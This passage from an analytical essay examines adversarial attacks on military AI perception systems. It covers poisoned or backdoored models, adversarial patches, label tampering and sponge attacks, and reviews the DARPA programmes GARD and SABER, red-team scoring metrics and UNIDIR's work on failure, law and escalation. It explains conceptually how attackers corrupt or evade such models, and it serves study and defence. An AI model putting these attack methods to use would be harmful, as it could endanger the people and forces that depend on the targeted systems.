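Attackers' behaviour so far supports the objection. In early 2024 researchers discovered more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, and others were still turning up a year later. According to the Sandia paper, the danger was in the file format, which let a model file run hidden code when opened. The attackers could have planted subtle triggers in the models, but they used ordinary malware instead.

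The usual reply is that quiet corruption is harder to notice. It has some force, and a rough calculation shows how much. Suppose an intruder can black out the drone feed, and the army restores it in two days. The alternative is to make the detector miss 5 percent of trucks. If the harm is simply proportional to the trucks missed, the quiet attack has to last 40 days before it does as much damage as the blackout:

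$$\frac{2 \text{ days}}{0.05} = 40 \text{ days}$$

But the harm isn't proportional to the number of trucks missed. A commander who knows the feed is down sends out a patrol, while one who trusts an empty screen doesn't. And if the intruder can choose which trucks disappear, 5 percent may include all the ones that matter. Quietly hiding those trucks could easily be worth more to the intruder than shutting down the feed in a long war or before a surprise attack, though probably not in a battle that lasts three days.

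However, attackers can also corrupt ordinary code without being noticed. The Juniper intruders also weakened the firewalls' encryption so that they could read protected traffic. An enemy who did the same to an army could read its messages while staying hidden, and most generals would prefer that to giving the army's detector a blind spot.

A better reply is that a backdoor keeps working after the intruder who planted it has lost access. Even if the defenders remove the intruder, change every password and reinstall every computer, they may then reload the poisoned model from their own archive. The model can also run on systems the intruder can't reach, such as a drone that stays off all networks during its mission. An enemy who expects to be locked out when war begins therefore has a reason to use peacetime access to plant a backdoor.

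How much cyber defence helps depends on when the enemy got in. Lohn recommends keeping a list of digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from files. If anyone alters a file, its fingerprint changes. In 2021 he found that machine-learning libraries generally didn't check fingerprints, or used a method that had been broken for 15 years. With a sound method, fingerprints would reveal tampering with a finished model. But if the intruder had altered the training photographs, the fingerprint would still match, because the army would have recorded it from a model that was already poisoned.

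The National Academies' committee wants the Air Force to extend "zero trust" to all its AI, so that every user, device and piece of software must prove its identity each time it requests something, even inside the network. The committee believes this would cover "much, if not all" of the ways to attack an AI system. That seems too generous, because proving that a photograph came from the army's own drone doesn't prove that the trucks in it were real, and public data comes from outside the system, as the committee acknowledges. An article that CSET carries makes the same point about AI in general, saying that the way people train it lets an enemy attack it without access to the network it runs on.

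The committee also recommends keeping training data on a separate network from operations, which would slow the quick retraining that RAND relies on. Feeding pictures from the front straight into training would let the Air Force adapt faster, but the enemy would have chosen some of what those pictures show. The committee calls this "an inherent trade-off", and its recommendations leave the Air Force to work out how to balance speed against security.

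## DARPA's two justifications: build defences in 2019, measure the danger in 2025

Neither RAND nor the National Academies could draw on a public test in which a skilled opponent attacked a working military AI system in the field. DARPA is now funding one through a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which it justified by saying that it did not know how serious the risk was. Six years before SABER, the agency had announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception), arguing that existing defences were weak. GARD set out to build defences without first finding out how much armies needed them.

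### The case for new defences

In 2019 DARPA based its argument on the state of the research. Attacks were becoming more complex and needed less and less knowledge of the target model. Defenders kept building protection against particular attacks, and attackers kept getting round it. DARPA thought the field looked "increasingly pessimistic" about keeping up, and it mentioned theoretical work suggesting that deep networks would always be open to attack. It therefore asked for defences against whole classes of attack and a theory of why the models fail.

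The most promising defence of the time, adversarial training, illustrates the difficulty. It builds the attacker's search into the defender's training:

$$\min_\theta \ \text{average of } \Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

For each photograph, the training software searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$, then adjusts the weights so that the model still gets the right answer. DARPA liked this approach because it should work against any attack within the limit, however the attacker found it. But training is slow because every step includes this search, and the engineers have to decide in advance how to measure the size of a change. For example, training a vehicle detector to withstand tiny changes to every pixel gives little reason to expect protection from a patterned panel on a truck's roof, which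 changes a few pixels completely and leaves most alone.

DARPA also explained that testing a model in bad conditions isn't enough, because an attacker can reliably produce an input that random noise would almost never produce. A detector could work correctly for a thousand hours in fog and dust and still fail on one pattern designed to fool it.

Even then, DARPA questioned how realistic the attacks were. It wrote that attackers in the literature "often unrealistically assume unbounded resources", and that much of the work on images used datasets too simple to properly evaluate large defences. It still wanted defences against blind and physical attacks, since screening files inside the network doesn't stop an attacker from painting a truck to fool the system. In 2025 it cited the difficulty of carrying out physical attacks as a reason to doubt that laboratory results carry over to battle.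 The two positions can both be right, because physical attacks are harder to carry out but also harder to screen out.

Hava Siegelmann, GARD's first manager, made a bolder claim in DARPA's 2019 press release *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*. She warned of "the chaos that could ensue in the near future" once attacks "now in their infancy" had matured. She gave no estimate with this forecast of how quickly they would mature. She also wanted machine learning to be "incapable of being deceived", a goal that seems inconsistent with the theoretical work mentioned in the agency's announcement six days later.

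### Scoring a defence

To judge the defences, DARPA compared four measurements of a model's accuracy. Let $N$ be its accuracy when nobody attacks it, $P$ its accuracy under attack with no defence, $B$ its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and $M$ its accuracy under attack with the new one. The two main scores were

$$\text{share of damage repaired} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad \text{gain over old defence} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

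Suppose a drone's detector finds 90 percent of vehicles normally and 10 percent under attack. An existing defence raises the rate under attack to 20 percent, and a new one raises it to 40. The new defence recovers three times as many points as the old one, but only 30 of the 80 lost. An army could therefore install the best defence available and still have drones that miss most vehicles during an attack on the detector.

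DARPA set minimum goals for both scores in each phase:

| Phase | Images | Sound and video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (12 months) | 30% repaired, 1.3 times the old defence | 30% repaired, 1.3 times the old defence |
| 2 (18 months) | 70% repaired, 2 times | 70% repaired, 10 times |
| 3 (18 months) | 95% repaired, 3 times | 95% repaired, 100 times |

Judging by the goals in the last row, DARPA apparently expected existing defences for sound and video to repair at most 1 percent of the damage from the attacks in the final phase, and existing image defences at most a third, though it didn't say so. A perfect defence repairs all the damage, so it can be 100 times better than an existing one only if the existing one repairs no more than 1 percent. DARPA may have chosen these goals partly because they are round numbers, but they are more specific than its remarks about pessimism.

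GARD's tests relied entirely on published attacks, and the programme did not let its researchers invent new ones, even though DARPA's complaint was that defences fail against attacks their designers didn't anticipate. The evaluators added attacks as other people published them, which helped, but a real enemy would study the defence and design an attack to beat it.

Otherwise the tests became harder in sensible ways. The second phase added query attacks, the third added white-box attacks, and every phase included at least one test in the physical world.

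### What GARD left behind

By December 2021 GARD's researchers had released a set of public tools (DARPA, 2021). Armory is a virtual testbed for trying defences against known attacks under changing conditions. It uses the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an existing library that GARD expanded. APRICOT is a dataset for studying how physical patches affect object detectors. Google contributed a collection of "test dummies", defences already known to be broken, so that newcomers can practise finding the faults.

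Bruce Draper, who then managed GARD, compared this openness to cryptography, where designers publish their methods and invite others to break them. The comparison is a good argument for publishing, but it's less reassuring about the defences. Cryptographers have methods that have survived decades of attempts to break them, while GARD's researchers were still teaching each other how to tell when a defence had failed. DARPA reported, much as it had in 2019, that developers often believed a defence would work against many attacks, only to find that small deviations defeated it.

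In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, Draper called techniques for defending trained models "brand new", and he didn't claim that the tools made military systems safe. The magazine also reported that a related programme, which it didn't name, would address the military more specifically.

In March 2024, during GARD's last year, Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran the programme, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had given some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which spreads the use of AI across the armed forces. He added that the tools could be customised for military needs, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). The office could then adapt the tools, but the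 transfer did not itself put a defence on a drone.

"State-of-the-art" corresponds to GARD's second score, the gain over an older defence. A commander would care more about the first, the share of damage repaired. Neither the 2021 release nor DARPA's programme web page, *GARD*, includes final results against the goals for either score.

DefenseScoop found in budget documents that the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025 because the work was ending. Officials also wrote in the documents that deception attacks "can enable adversaries to take control of autonomous systems", a much more military claim than DARPA made when it announced GARD. Turek described the threat more mildly, saying that somebody with knowledge of the algorithm could "sometimes" create an attack that works in the physical world, such as a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for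 a school bus.

### The argument from "pristine control"

DARPA announced SABER in January 2025. ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Announces Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness Program* (2025) reported that the agency wanted a model red team, a group that plays the enemy, to evaluate autonomous ground and air systems that could enter service within one to three years. DARPA published its full argument on 12 March in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025).

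It starts from the same research that had worried the agency in 2019. Laboratories had shown many ways to make models err, but most had given the attacker "pristine control" of the data and unrestricted access to the model. DARPA warned that such results may mislead people about how well the attacks would work in military use.

DARPA identified two omissions in earlier research. First, researchers usually began with the model's weights and didn't ask how an enemy would get them or deliver the attack. Second, they left out movement and weather. They generally worked with single pieces of data that they could control completely, whereas a military camera and its target both move, the light changes, and the sensor processes the data before the model receives it. DARPA concluded that earlier work gives "a large upper bound" on what attacks can do, and that it is "an open question" whether attacks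 reach that bound in practice.

DARPA also worried about believing the laboratory results too readily, writing that they may make the Pentagon less willing to adopt AI. If the danger turns out to be small, a military that held back would have needlessly given up faster and better decisions.

Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel who manages SABER, put the point more starkly in his slides for prospective bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). He called the operational security risks "unknown" and wrote that armies were using such systems without knowing those risks. DARPA's web page for the programme, *SABER*, describes the risks as "largely unknown" and states that the military has a "limited ability" to assess them. The trade press was using stronger wording by February 2026, when Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems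 to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reported that there was no way to assess deployed systems.

Bastian also wrote that nobody had demonstrated adversarial attacks in operational settings. RAND's desert test is consistent with his claim, because the patches failed and the detectors were public models that RAND had adapted.

### Is a laboratory result an upper bound?

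DARPA's reasoning holds for a single attack. A patch might make a detector miss 80 percent of trucks when its designer has the model's weights and inserts the pattern directly into the image file. The same patch should do no better when the designer lacks the weights and a moving drone films a printed copy through dust. RAND's desert patches behaved this way.

The reasoning is weaker for attacks in general. An attacker's search seldom finds the worst possible change, so a laboratory result is also a lower bound on how badly the model could fail, and somebody may later publish a better attack. A real enemy may also combine methods that academics study separately, which Bastian considers the main unknown. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), he said nobody had fully explored how an adversary could "combine these things to cause real harm". In SIGNAL Media's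 *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he said earlier work had concentrated too much on the model, when an enemy could also attack its surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the development process.

The unit of measurement also changes, from a model's accuracy, which laboratory papers usually report, to what the machine does, which is what an army cares about. Suppose a self-driving vehicle checks for obstacles once a second, and an attack makes it detect a false one in 2 percent of checks. If it stops for 25 seconds each time, it will drive for about 50 seconds between stops and lose a third of its average speed. In another vehicle, the radar might always override the camera, so an attack that ruined the camera's accuracy would not slow it down. An accuracy figure alone therefore can't put an upper or lower limit on an attack's effect on a mission.

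### Slower vehicles and failed drone missions

SABER's main measurements are of missions. DARPA planned two exercises of nine months each, on systems that other programmes had already built:

| | First exercise | Second exercise |
|---|---|---|
| System | Self-driving ground vehicle | Rotary-wing drone |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal imaging, GPS, lidar and radar | Cameras and thermal imaging |
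| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed on the way to a goal | Share of reconnaissance or strike missions completed |
| Movement | Mostly predictable paths | Approach from any direction |
| Planned location | Seattle, Washington | West Point, New York |

Each exercise contains four week-long experiments, in months one, three, six and nine. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. After that, it can use tools that SABER's contractors have developed. A government team plans the exercises, runs the attacks and assesses the results, while the system's developers supply and operate it.

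Speed and mission success are good measures. If a vehicle mistakes a bush for a rock and drives round it without slowing down, the mistake has no military importance and, correctly, wouldn't affect SABER's main measure. But neither measure captures the effect on a battle, where a convoy arriving twenty minutes late may matter a great deal or not at all.

One bidder's question named DARPA's own RACER vehicles as the ground system, and the agency answered without correcting it. In a mid-October exercise at Fort Knox, Kentucky, four RACER vehicles autonomously drove as a pack and detected simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. A person had to approve any shot. The testers considered the vehicles ready for deployment.

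In its answers to bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA says the red team has to consider several sensors at once. The exercises should therefore give the first direct evidence on RAND's hope that sensor fusion defeats most attacks. The organisers will also experiment with how noticeable an attack is. They will test tampered training data too, with no guarantee that the system's developers will use it when they retrain. This is useful because the Johns Hopkins backdoor experiment skipped the step of getting tampered data into training.

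SABER covers models that interpret sensor data. DARPA excluded generative models, so the results won't apply to a language model in a headquarters. The red team may break into computers to reach the AI, but it gets no credit for attacks that bypass the AI, such as disabling the steering directly. This rule keeps the programme focused on AI, but it also means that SABER won't compare attacks on AI with ordinary jamming or sabotage, the comparison RAND thought mattered most. For example, if the red team halves a vehicle's speed by confusing its perception, an officer would still want to know whether a physical obstacle such as a ditch would have slowed it as much.

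### What the red team may know

DARPA wrote in the announcement that the red team would get no advance access to the system, which rules out passwords, sensors with backdoors already installed, and model weights. Nineteen days later, it said in the FAQ that it would experiment with white-box, gray-box, black-box and "hidden-box" access. It didn't define "hidden-box" access, which seems to be what it called a blind attack in 2019.

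Most of the conflict disappears if the organisers give the red team information but not access. They can tell the team what sort of network a vehicle uses and leave it to find a way in. DARPA promised only general information about each system at the start and expected the red team to gain access as part of the attack.

White-box runs are harder to explain because they require the weights. Either the red team must obtain the weights itself before such a run, or DARPA relaxed its rule for some runs. The second explanation fits the FAQ better, since DARPA says there that it will provide different amounts of information to study the effect of different access levels. If so, the announcement describes the normal starting point, which DARPA deliberately varies in some runs.

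Varying access is a good idea, because it shows how much secrecy is worth. RAND had tried this on tiny pictures and found that it was worth little. If $d_k$ is the damage an attacker does with access level $k$, and $q_k$ is the chance that a real enemy has that level, the expected damage from an attempt is

$$\sum_k q_k\, d_k$$

Suppose a white-box attack cuts a vehicle's speed by 50 percent and a hidden-box attack cuts it by 5 percent. If an enemy has a one-in-ten chance of getting the model's weights and otherwise uses the hidden-box attack, the average loss of speed is $0.1 \times 50 + 0.9 \times 5$, or 9.5 percent. SABER can measure the damage at each level of access. It will be less useful for estimating how likely an enemy is to gain that access, because a red team on an American test range is a rough guide to what a foreign intelligence service could steal.

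Testing every level also takes a lot of flying. Suppose drones complete 80 percent of their missions normally and 60 percent under attack. By the usual statistical standards, a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference requires about 80 missions of each kind. One set without an attack and one for each of four access levels makes 400 missions, or about 57 a day for a week. Measuring average speed should take fewer runs, since every drive gives a measurement instead of just a success or failure. The drone tests will probably show large effects clearly, but not small ones.

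### One score for damage, time and cost

DARPA combines the results into a single score, the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric:

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower $P$ means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of producing and delivering the attack, each scaled between zero and one. The weights $\theta$ reflect how much each matters in the exercise. A red team scores well if it does a lot of damage quickly and cheaply. DARPA wants the score to rise above the baseline by 10 percent in month three, 20 percent in month six and 40 percent in month nine.

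Including time and cost is a real improvement on laboratory practice, where researchers may spend weeks of computing on one picture. But the combined score can rise without any change in the danger to the mission. Take a vehicle that averages 20 km/h when nobody attacks it, and give the three weights equal values:

| | Speed under attack | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18 km/h | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.43 |
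| Faster and cheaper attack | 18 km/h | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.00 |
| More damaging attack | 6 km/h | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.00 |

Both of the later attacks meet DARPA's final target of a 40 percent increase, but one would barely affect a supply convoy while the other would nearly stop it. DARPA says it designed the metric to show trade-offs, not to find a single best attack, so the organisers presumably plan to examine the three parts separately. Anyone who later sees only a headline score should ask for the value of $P$.

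The target also measures the red team's progress rather than risk. If the existing tools achieve almost nothing in month one, a 40 percent improvement may still be close to nothing. Bastian told bidders that the inverse of the score is "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but the inverse falls as attacks become more effective, whereas risk rises.

### Contracts and calendar

DARPA told bidders to plan for a start in early November 2025. The known contracts began or appeared later:

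- Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4,699,075 and runs from 1 February 2026 to 31 January 2028. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026), a page from a database of government contracts, records 51 bids.
- BAE Systems received $3,888,370, also awarded on 1 February, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).
- Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract on 4 May. It is developing physical attack techniques and will take part in the field tests.

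Together they come to about $12.6 million over two years. That isn't directly comparable to the $10 million requested for GARD in a single year, because it leaves out any other contracts and the government's own team. DARPA had warned bidders of a "limited budget". A summary of the agency's budget on HigherGov lists "robustness of battlefield AI systems", presumably SABER, but without a separate figure, so the amount requested for SABER remains unclear.

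In the notice of BAE's award, officials justified the type of contract by citing "significant research uncertainties" and a lack of historical data. This is mostly standard contracting language about costs, and DARPA has general approval to use this kind of contract for all its research, so the notice is weak evidence that nobody understands the risk of adversarial attacks.

If DARPA counts its 24 months from February 2026, the ground-vehicle exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. The baseline experiment would have taken place in June 2026 and the next one in August, and another would be due in November. No results appear to be public as of early October 2026.

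### Reading two requests for money

Although both announcements are requests for proposals, the 2019 case holds up well because anyone could check it against published work. Defences kept failing, and Draper's account confirms that they were still failing two years later.

The 2025 case rests on an absence of evidence, which is harder for outsiders to check. Bastian was well placed to know of any successful demonstration in the field, though he couldn't have mentioned a secret one on a public slide. He and his colleagues warned that the frightening laboratory results may mislead, and their warning is more credible because they could have raised money more easily by repeating those results at face value.

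Saying that the risk is unknown is also convenient for DARPA, because it can justify a measuring programme whether the risk is large or small. DARPA also has a motive to hope that attacks fail, since it is concerned that fear of them could slow the adoption of AI. Neither point makes the claim false, but both are reasons not to assume that DARPA means "high" or "low" when it says "unknown".

The order of the two programmes is a little odd, since an agency would normally measure a danger before paying to prevent it. GARD was cheap by Pentagon standards and defences take years to develop, so starting early was defensible. However, the two programmes are still not linked. DARPA says SABER is "not interested in defense", and although the red team will pass on what it learns, making the systems more robust is outside the programme. The exercises could show that an attack slows a vehicle without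 showing whether any of GARD's tools would have helped. They also will not properly test RAND's claim that a discovered attack can be used only once, because that depends on how fast the developers repair the system.

If the red team stops a drone under realistic conditions, it will have shown that at least one capable group can stop that drone, but a failure wouldn't rule out success by a better-funded enemy with several years to prepare. The public may not hear about either outcome, because much of the work is secret and contractors need DARPA's approval to publish. DARPA would have the most reason to withhold a successful attack on a vehicle about to enter service, so a lack of published successes will be weak evidence that the systems are safe.

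## UN and arms control researchers: unpredictable failure, law and escalation

SABER's exercises should show how much an attack slows a vehicle or how many drone missions it ruins. Diplomats who discuss rules for autonomous weapons worry instead about who would be responsible if a system that enemies rarely fool still fired on a civilian bus. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which is based in Geneva and depends on voluntary funding, has studied autonomy in weapons since 2013. Much of its work addresses questions from the Group of Governmental Experts, the UN forum where states discuss lethal autonomous weapons.

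UNIDIR's researchers want to know whether a commander can foresee a system's failures and take responsibility for them. Holland Michel (2020) wrote in *The Black Box, Unlocked* that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. By that standard, an attack is a problem because it makes the system harder to predict, and its success rate is secondary.

### Certain to fail, impossible to predict

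An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data used to develop and test it. Such data are hard to get in war, because conditions keep changing and the enemy tries to corrupt the data. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, concludes that these systems will inevitably fail in ways that nobody can anticipate.

The two halves of that conclusion are compatible. Suppose a detector makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 decisions, and an army relies on it for 50,000 decisions in a campaign. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one is

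$$1-(1-0.0001)^{50{,}000} \approx 99.3\%$$

The army can be nearly sure of a serious mistake without knowing when it will come or what the detector will get wrong.

It also can't be sure of the one-in-10,000 rate, which depends on the conditions in which the army measured it. Take a simpler detector that misses 1 percent of vehicles in clear weather and 20 percent in fog:

| | Share of sightings in fog | Vehicles missed |
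|---|---|---|
| The army's tests | 10% | 2.9% |
| A foggy campaign | 50% | 10.5% |
| An enemy who drives only in fog | 100% | 20% |

The enemy in the last row knows nothing about gradients and has not touched the model or its training data. If the army had never tested in fog, it would have expected to miss 1 percent.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an account of the 2021 report, gives a similar example of a camera trained in desert glare that misreads a headlight's reflection on a foggy morning. It also describes a real demonstration from October 2020, in which an executive at a military sensor company boasted that an algorithm could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Meanwhile, the video, which the company presumably chose itself, marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets.

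### Enemy interference as a data problem

*The Role of Data in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Kostopoulos, 2019), a UNIDIR primer for policymakers, discussed threats to data in adversarial environments. By 2021, UNIDIR researchers were treating enemy interference as one of several causes of bad data. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021), a summary of the institute's research, lists the common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and differences between the data used in development and the data encountered in use. Enemy action can cause any of these problems, as can ordinary faults such as a dirty lens.

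Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that wrongly reports very few civilians in an area "as a result of spoofing or bad data". Soldiers who act on the report can't tell which caused the error and may have no time to check in a fast operation, and the danger to civilians is the same in both cases.

This grouping includes crude tricks, such as Russia's striped trucks, without any argument over whether they count as adversarial machine learning. But it also makes it easy to assume that attacks are inevitable because accidents are. Fog occurs without anyone intending it, while an enemy has to want to deceive the system, learn enough about it and find a method that works outdoors. In UNIDIR (2021), the press release for the report, Holland Michel says that the failures of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The arithmetic above supports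 him for failures as a whole, but it doesn't show that an enemy will cause any of them.

Spazian and colleagues give no rate for either kind of failure. They write that existing tests are poorly suited to finding the vulnerabilities of autonomous systems or assessing how likely they are. DARPA later took a similar view, stating that the risk is unknown. They are also wary of technical fixes. Redundant components, for instance, can make a system more complex or encourage its operators to trust it too much. Sensor fusion may carry the same risk, because an operator who would question a mistaken reading from one sensor may accept it when three sensors agree.

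### Accidents and attacks in the 2023 taxonomy

Two years later, Puscas's *AI and International Security*, written for UNIDIR, separated unintended failures from deliberate attacks, which the earlier work had grouped together. Her taxonomy classes the failures as safety risks and the attacks as cybersecurity risks. A third group covers human misuse of a working system, such as trusting it too much. She then lists miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons as three dangers to international security.

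The separation is useful because the remedies differ. An army can reduce accidents by testing in more of the conditions it expects to meet, but an enemy can look for whatever the tests left out. The two categories overlap, though. Her list of safety failures includes "natural adversarial examples", inputs that fool a model although nobody designed them to, and she points out that an enemy can exploit a flaw that began as an accident.

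She also describes "sponge" attacks, which most of the military assessments pass over. These feed a neural network inputs that make it use far more energy and computing power than usual, so that it slows down or stops. A drone under such an attack might identify every truck correctly, and so have a perfect accuracy score, but do so too late to act on it.

Puscas is more balanced about the difficulty of attacks than the general warnings are. She accepts that many attacks are laborious, and that adversarial examples, which attract a large share of AI safety research, are in many contexts "not the most plausible" form of attack. Her evidence that attacks are easy comes largely from Lohn's afternoon of programming at Georgetown. She also interviewed Lohn, so her report doesn't independently confirm his findings.

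She gives too much credit to one experiment, in which researchers digitally laid patches over aerial pictures of military aircraft and hid the aircraft from a detector. They never printed the patches, but she thinks the set-up would probably carry over to real life. RAND's patches also worked when the team pasted them into pictures, but then failed in the desert. A large parked aircraft does suit the attacker better than a moving Jeep, because it stays still and has room for a much bigger pattern.

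The taxonomy doesn't rank its risks. Puscas quotes a NIST definition of risk that includes probability, but she concentrates on consequences, such as war or worse relations between states. She was preparing for talks on confidence-building measures, such as exchanging information, by which states try to reduce mistrust. An unranked list suits diplomats who have yet to agree on what to discuss, but a defence ministry can't use it to divide a budget.

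### The civilian buses

The taxonomy's most vivid example is a hypothetical mission in which an armed drone looks for a column of military vehicles. Puscas describes two versions of an attack on the mission.

In the first scenario, a third party gains access to the model and alters which objects in its dataset count as "enemy". The drone classifies civilian buses as military vehicles with high confidence. Its operators, who are in a hurry, approve the strike and hit the buses. In the second, someone paints military insignia on the buses and other markings on the real targets. The drone reports the buses and misses the military vehicles, but the operators realise what has happened, hold their fire and switch off the recognition software.

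If the operators look at the pictures, the outcomes should be reversed. In the first version, the buses look like ordinary buses, and most people would see the mistake at a glance. In the second, they carry military insignia, which could fool a person too. The outcome depends on whether the operators check the picture or just trust the confidence score, and a hurried crew could make the fatal mistake in either version.

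The first version is also unclear about the type of attack. The main text describes tampering with a dataset's labels, which is poisoning and works only if somebody then trains the model on those labels. But a note calls it a white-box attack that digitally alters the system's inputs, which is evasion. An air force would need different defences against each, and an investigator would look for the culprit in different places.

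The second version is more plausible because paint is cheap and the attacker needs no access to the drone. It also succeeds militarily without killing anyone, since the real column escapes and the operators stop using their software.

Both versions depend on someone wanting the drone to hit the wrong thing. Most armies that try to fool a detector want it to miss their trucks, but someone who wants to discredit the drone's owner or start a dispute might want it to see a military target where there is none. RAND left decoys out of its tests, so its doubts about hiding objects don't settle whether the bus attack would work. Its results don't suggest that the attack would be easy either, because a pattern that produces false detections doesn't necessarily produce the right kind in the right place.

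States broadly agree with the old demand that people keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, but the bus attack complicates it for lawyers. Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022) write in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* that until recently few people in that debate took deliberate manipulation seriously. They think attacks on learning systems are changing this. If a person only has to approve whatever the software recommends, the first version of the bus attack defeats that control. Requiring the person to look at the target before approving a strike is a much better safeguard, at least against errors that a human eye can catch.

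### From a manipulated drone to a wider conflict

A manipulated system could also make a conflict worse, but only if its error causes harm or alarm and the other government mistakes the error for a deliberate act and responds before anyone can explain. Danks argued in 2020 that unpredictable responses from a system under attack make military encounters less stable.

In the clearest escalation scenario in Puscas, a precaution against interference causes an incident without any successful attack. A surveillance drone flying near a disputed border has camera-based navigation, which its owner added in case an enemy jams or fakes the GPS signal. The cameras can't cope with a cluttered landscape of lakes, mountains and villages, and the drone strays into the neighbour's airspace at a time of high tension. The neighbour may take this for a provocation and shoot.

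This makes the escalation argument stronger in one way, because the argument doesn't depend on whether adversarial attacks are feasible. It also means that the argument can't be used as evidence about those attacks. Manipulation adds doubt over who is to blame. The drone's owner may be telling the truth when it says that a third party tampered with the drone, but a government that had sent the drone on purpose could say the same. Puscas warns that the possible involvement of a third party could increase mistrust and make it harder to end hostilities. The other government can still accept the explanation, and is more likely to if the two sides have agreed beforehand on how to exchange evidence after an incident.

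Speed is the other concern. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a road map for UNIDIR by Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), attributes the risk of unintended escalation to rapid AI-supported decisions and to autonomy. If software cuts analysis from hours to seconds, officials have less time to check whether a report is true. The executive summary mentions adversarial attacks in only one sentence, which states that cybersecurity weaknesses expose AI systems to them and that strict security measures are necessary. It lists these attacks among technological problems and escalation among security problems, but does not explain how one could lead to the other.

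UNIDIR also submitted a nearly identical text to the UN under General Assembly resolution 79/239. The Assembly adopted the resolution, its first on military AI, in December 2024 and invited views on the opportunities and risks. Persi Paoli and colleagues repeat the sentence about attacks in the submission, so the two documents count as a single, brief judgment. Most of their ten recommendations concern institutions, such as a regular UN forum, voluntary norms and better training, and would be about as useful if every failure were an accident.

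### How much a grave consequence can prove

In *Securing AI-based Security Systems*, a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Scott-Hayward (2022) writes that AI has the same weaknesses in autonomous weapons as in other systems, but that exploiting them in weapons could do much greater harm. She asks readers to consider an attack that makes a weapon identify the wrong target. Her worked examples are civilian, mainly network intrusion detection and facial recognition.

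Comiter had recommended better intrusion detection as a defence for AI. She uses the network case to correct this, pointing out that an attacker can fool the detectors too. This is a good point about networks, but it is of little help in judging whether anyone can mislead a missile's camera.

Gravity does matter to a decision. Let $H$ be the harm from a mistaken strike, $c$ the cost of a precaution, and $p_{\text{accident}}$ and $p_{\text{attack}}$ the chances per strike of a mistake that the precaution would prevent. It is worth having when

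$$(p_{\text{accident}} + p_{\text{attack}})\,H > c$$

Suppose that requiring a second person to check the image lets one in 200 real targets escape, and that the government considers hitting a bus 100 times worse than losing a target. The second check is then worthwhile if it prevents a strike on a bus more than once in 20,000 strikes. A graver harm would lower that threshold, but it is not evidence that the real probability exceeds it.

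If accidental errors of this kind happen once in 5,000 strikes, the government should require the second check even if it thinks no enemy will ever fool the drone. The case for a precaution that works only against attacks, such as training the model on adversarial examples, depends on $p_{\text{attack}}$ alone, and the severity of the possible harm can't replace evidence that an attack is feasible. UNIDIR's practice of treating accidents and interference together therefore supports human checks and limits on where a weapon may operate much more strongly than it supports spending on specialised defences.

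### What a legal review has to foresee

States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Spazian and colleagues say that such a review of an autonomous weapon would have to identify anything that can make it fail, including "adversarial data threats", model the effects of each failure, and judge whether the people using the weapon could respond in time. On this legal view, waiting for an enemy to prove that an attack is feasible would be negligent, because trying to deceive the other side's weapons is a normal part of war.

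Responsibility for harm depends on whether anyone could have foreseen it. Spazian and colleagues explain that if a review gives an army no specific reason to expect a certain data problem, the army wouldn't have to plan for it, and nobody could reasonably blame the army for the resulting harm. Yet everyone knows that autonomous systems fail, and this general knowledge may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. They call this the "known unknowns" paradox.

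If only specific warnings count, armies have an incentive to test less, because they will discover fewer flaws and have fewer to answer for. Published research on attacks makes it harder to plead ignorance. After thousands of papers on how to fool image recognition, an air force could hardly claim that it had no reason to expect markings on a vehicle to confuse its detector. It could still truthfully say that it didn't foresee a particular backdoor, since nobody can test every possible trigger.

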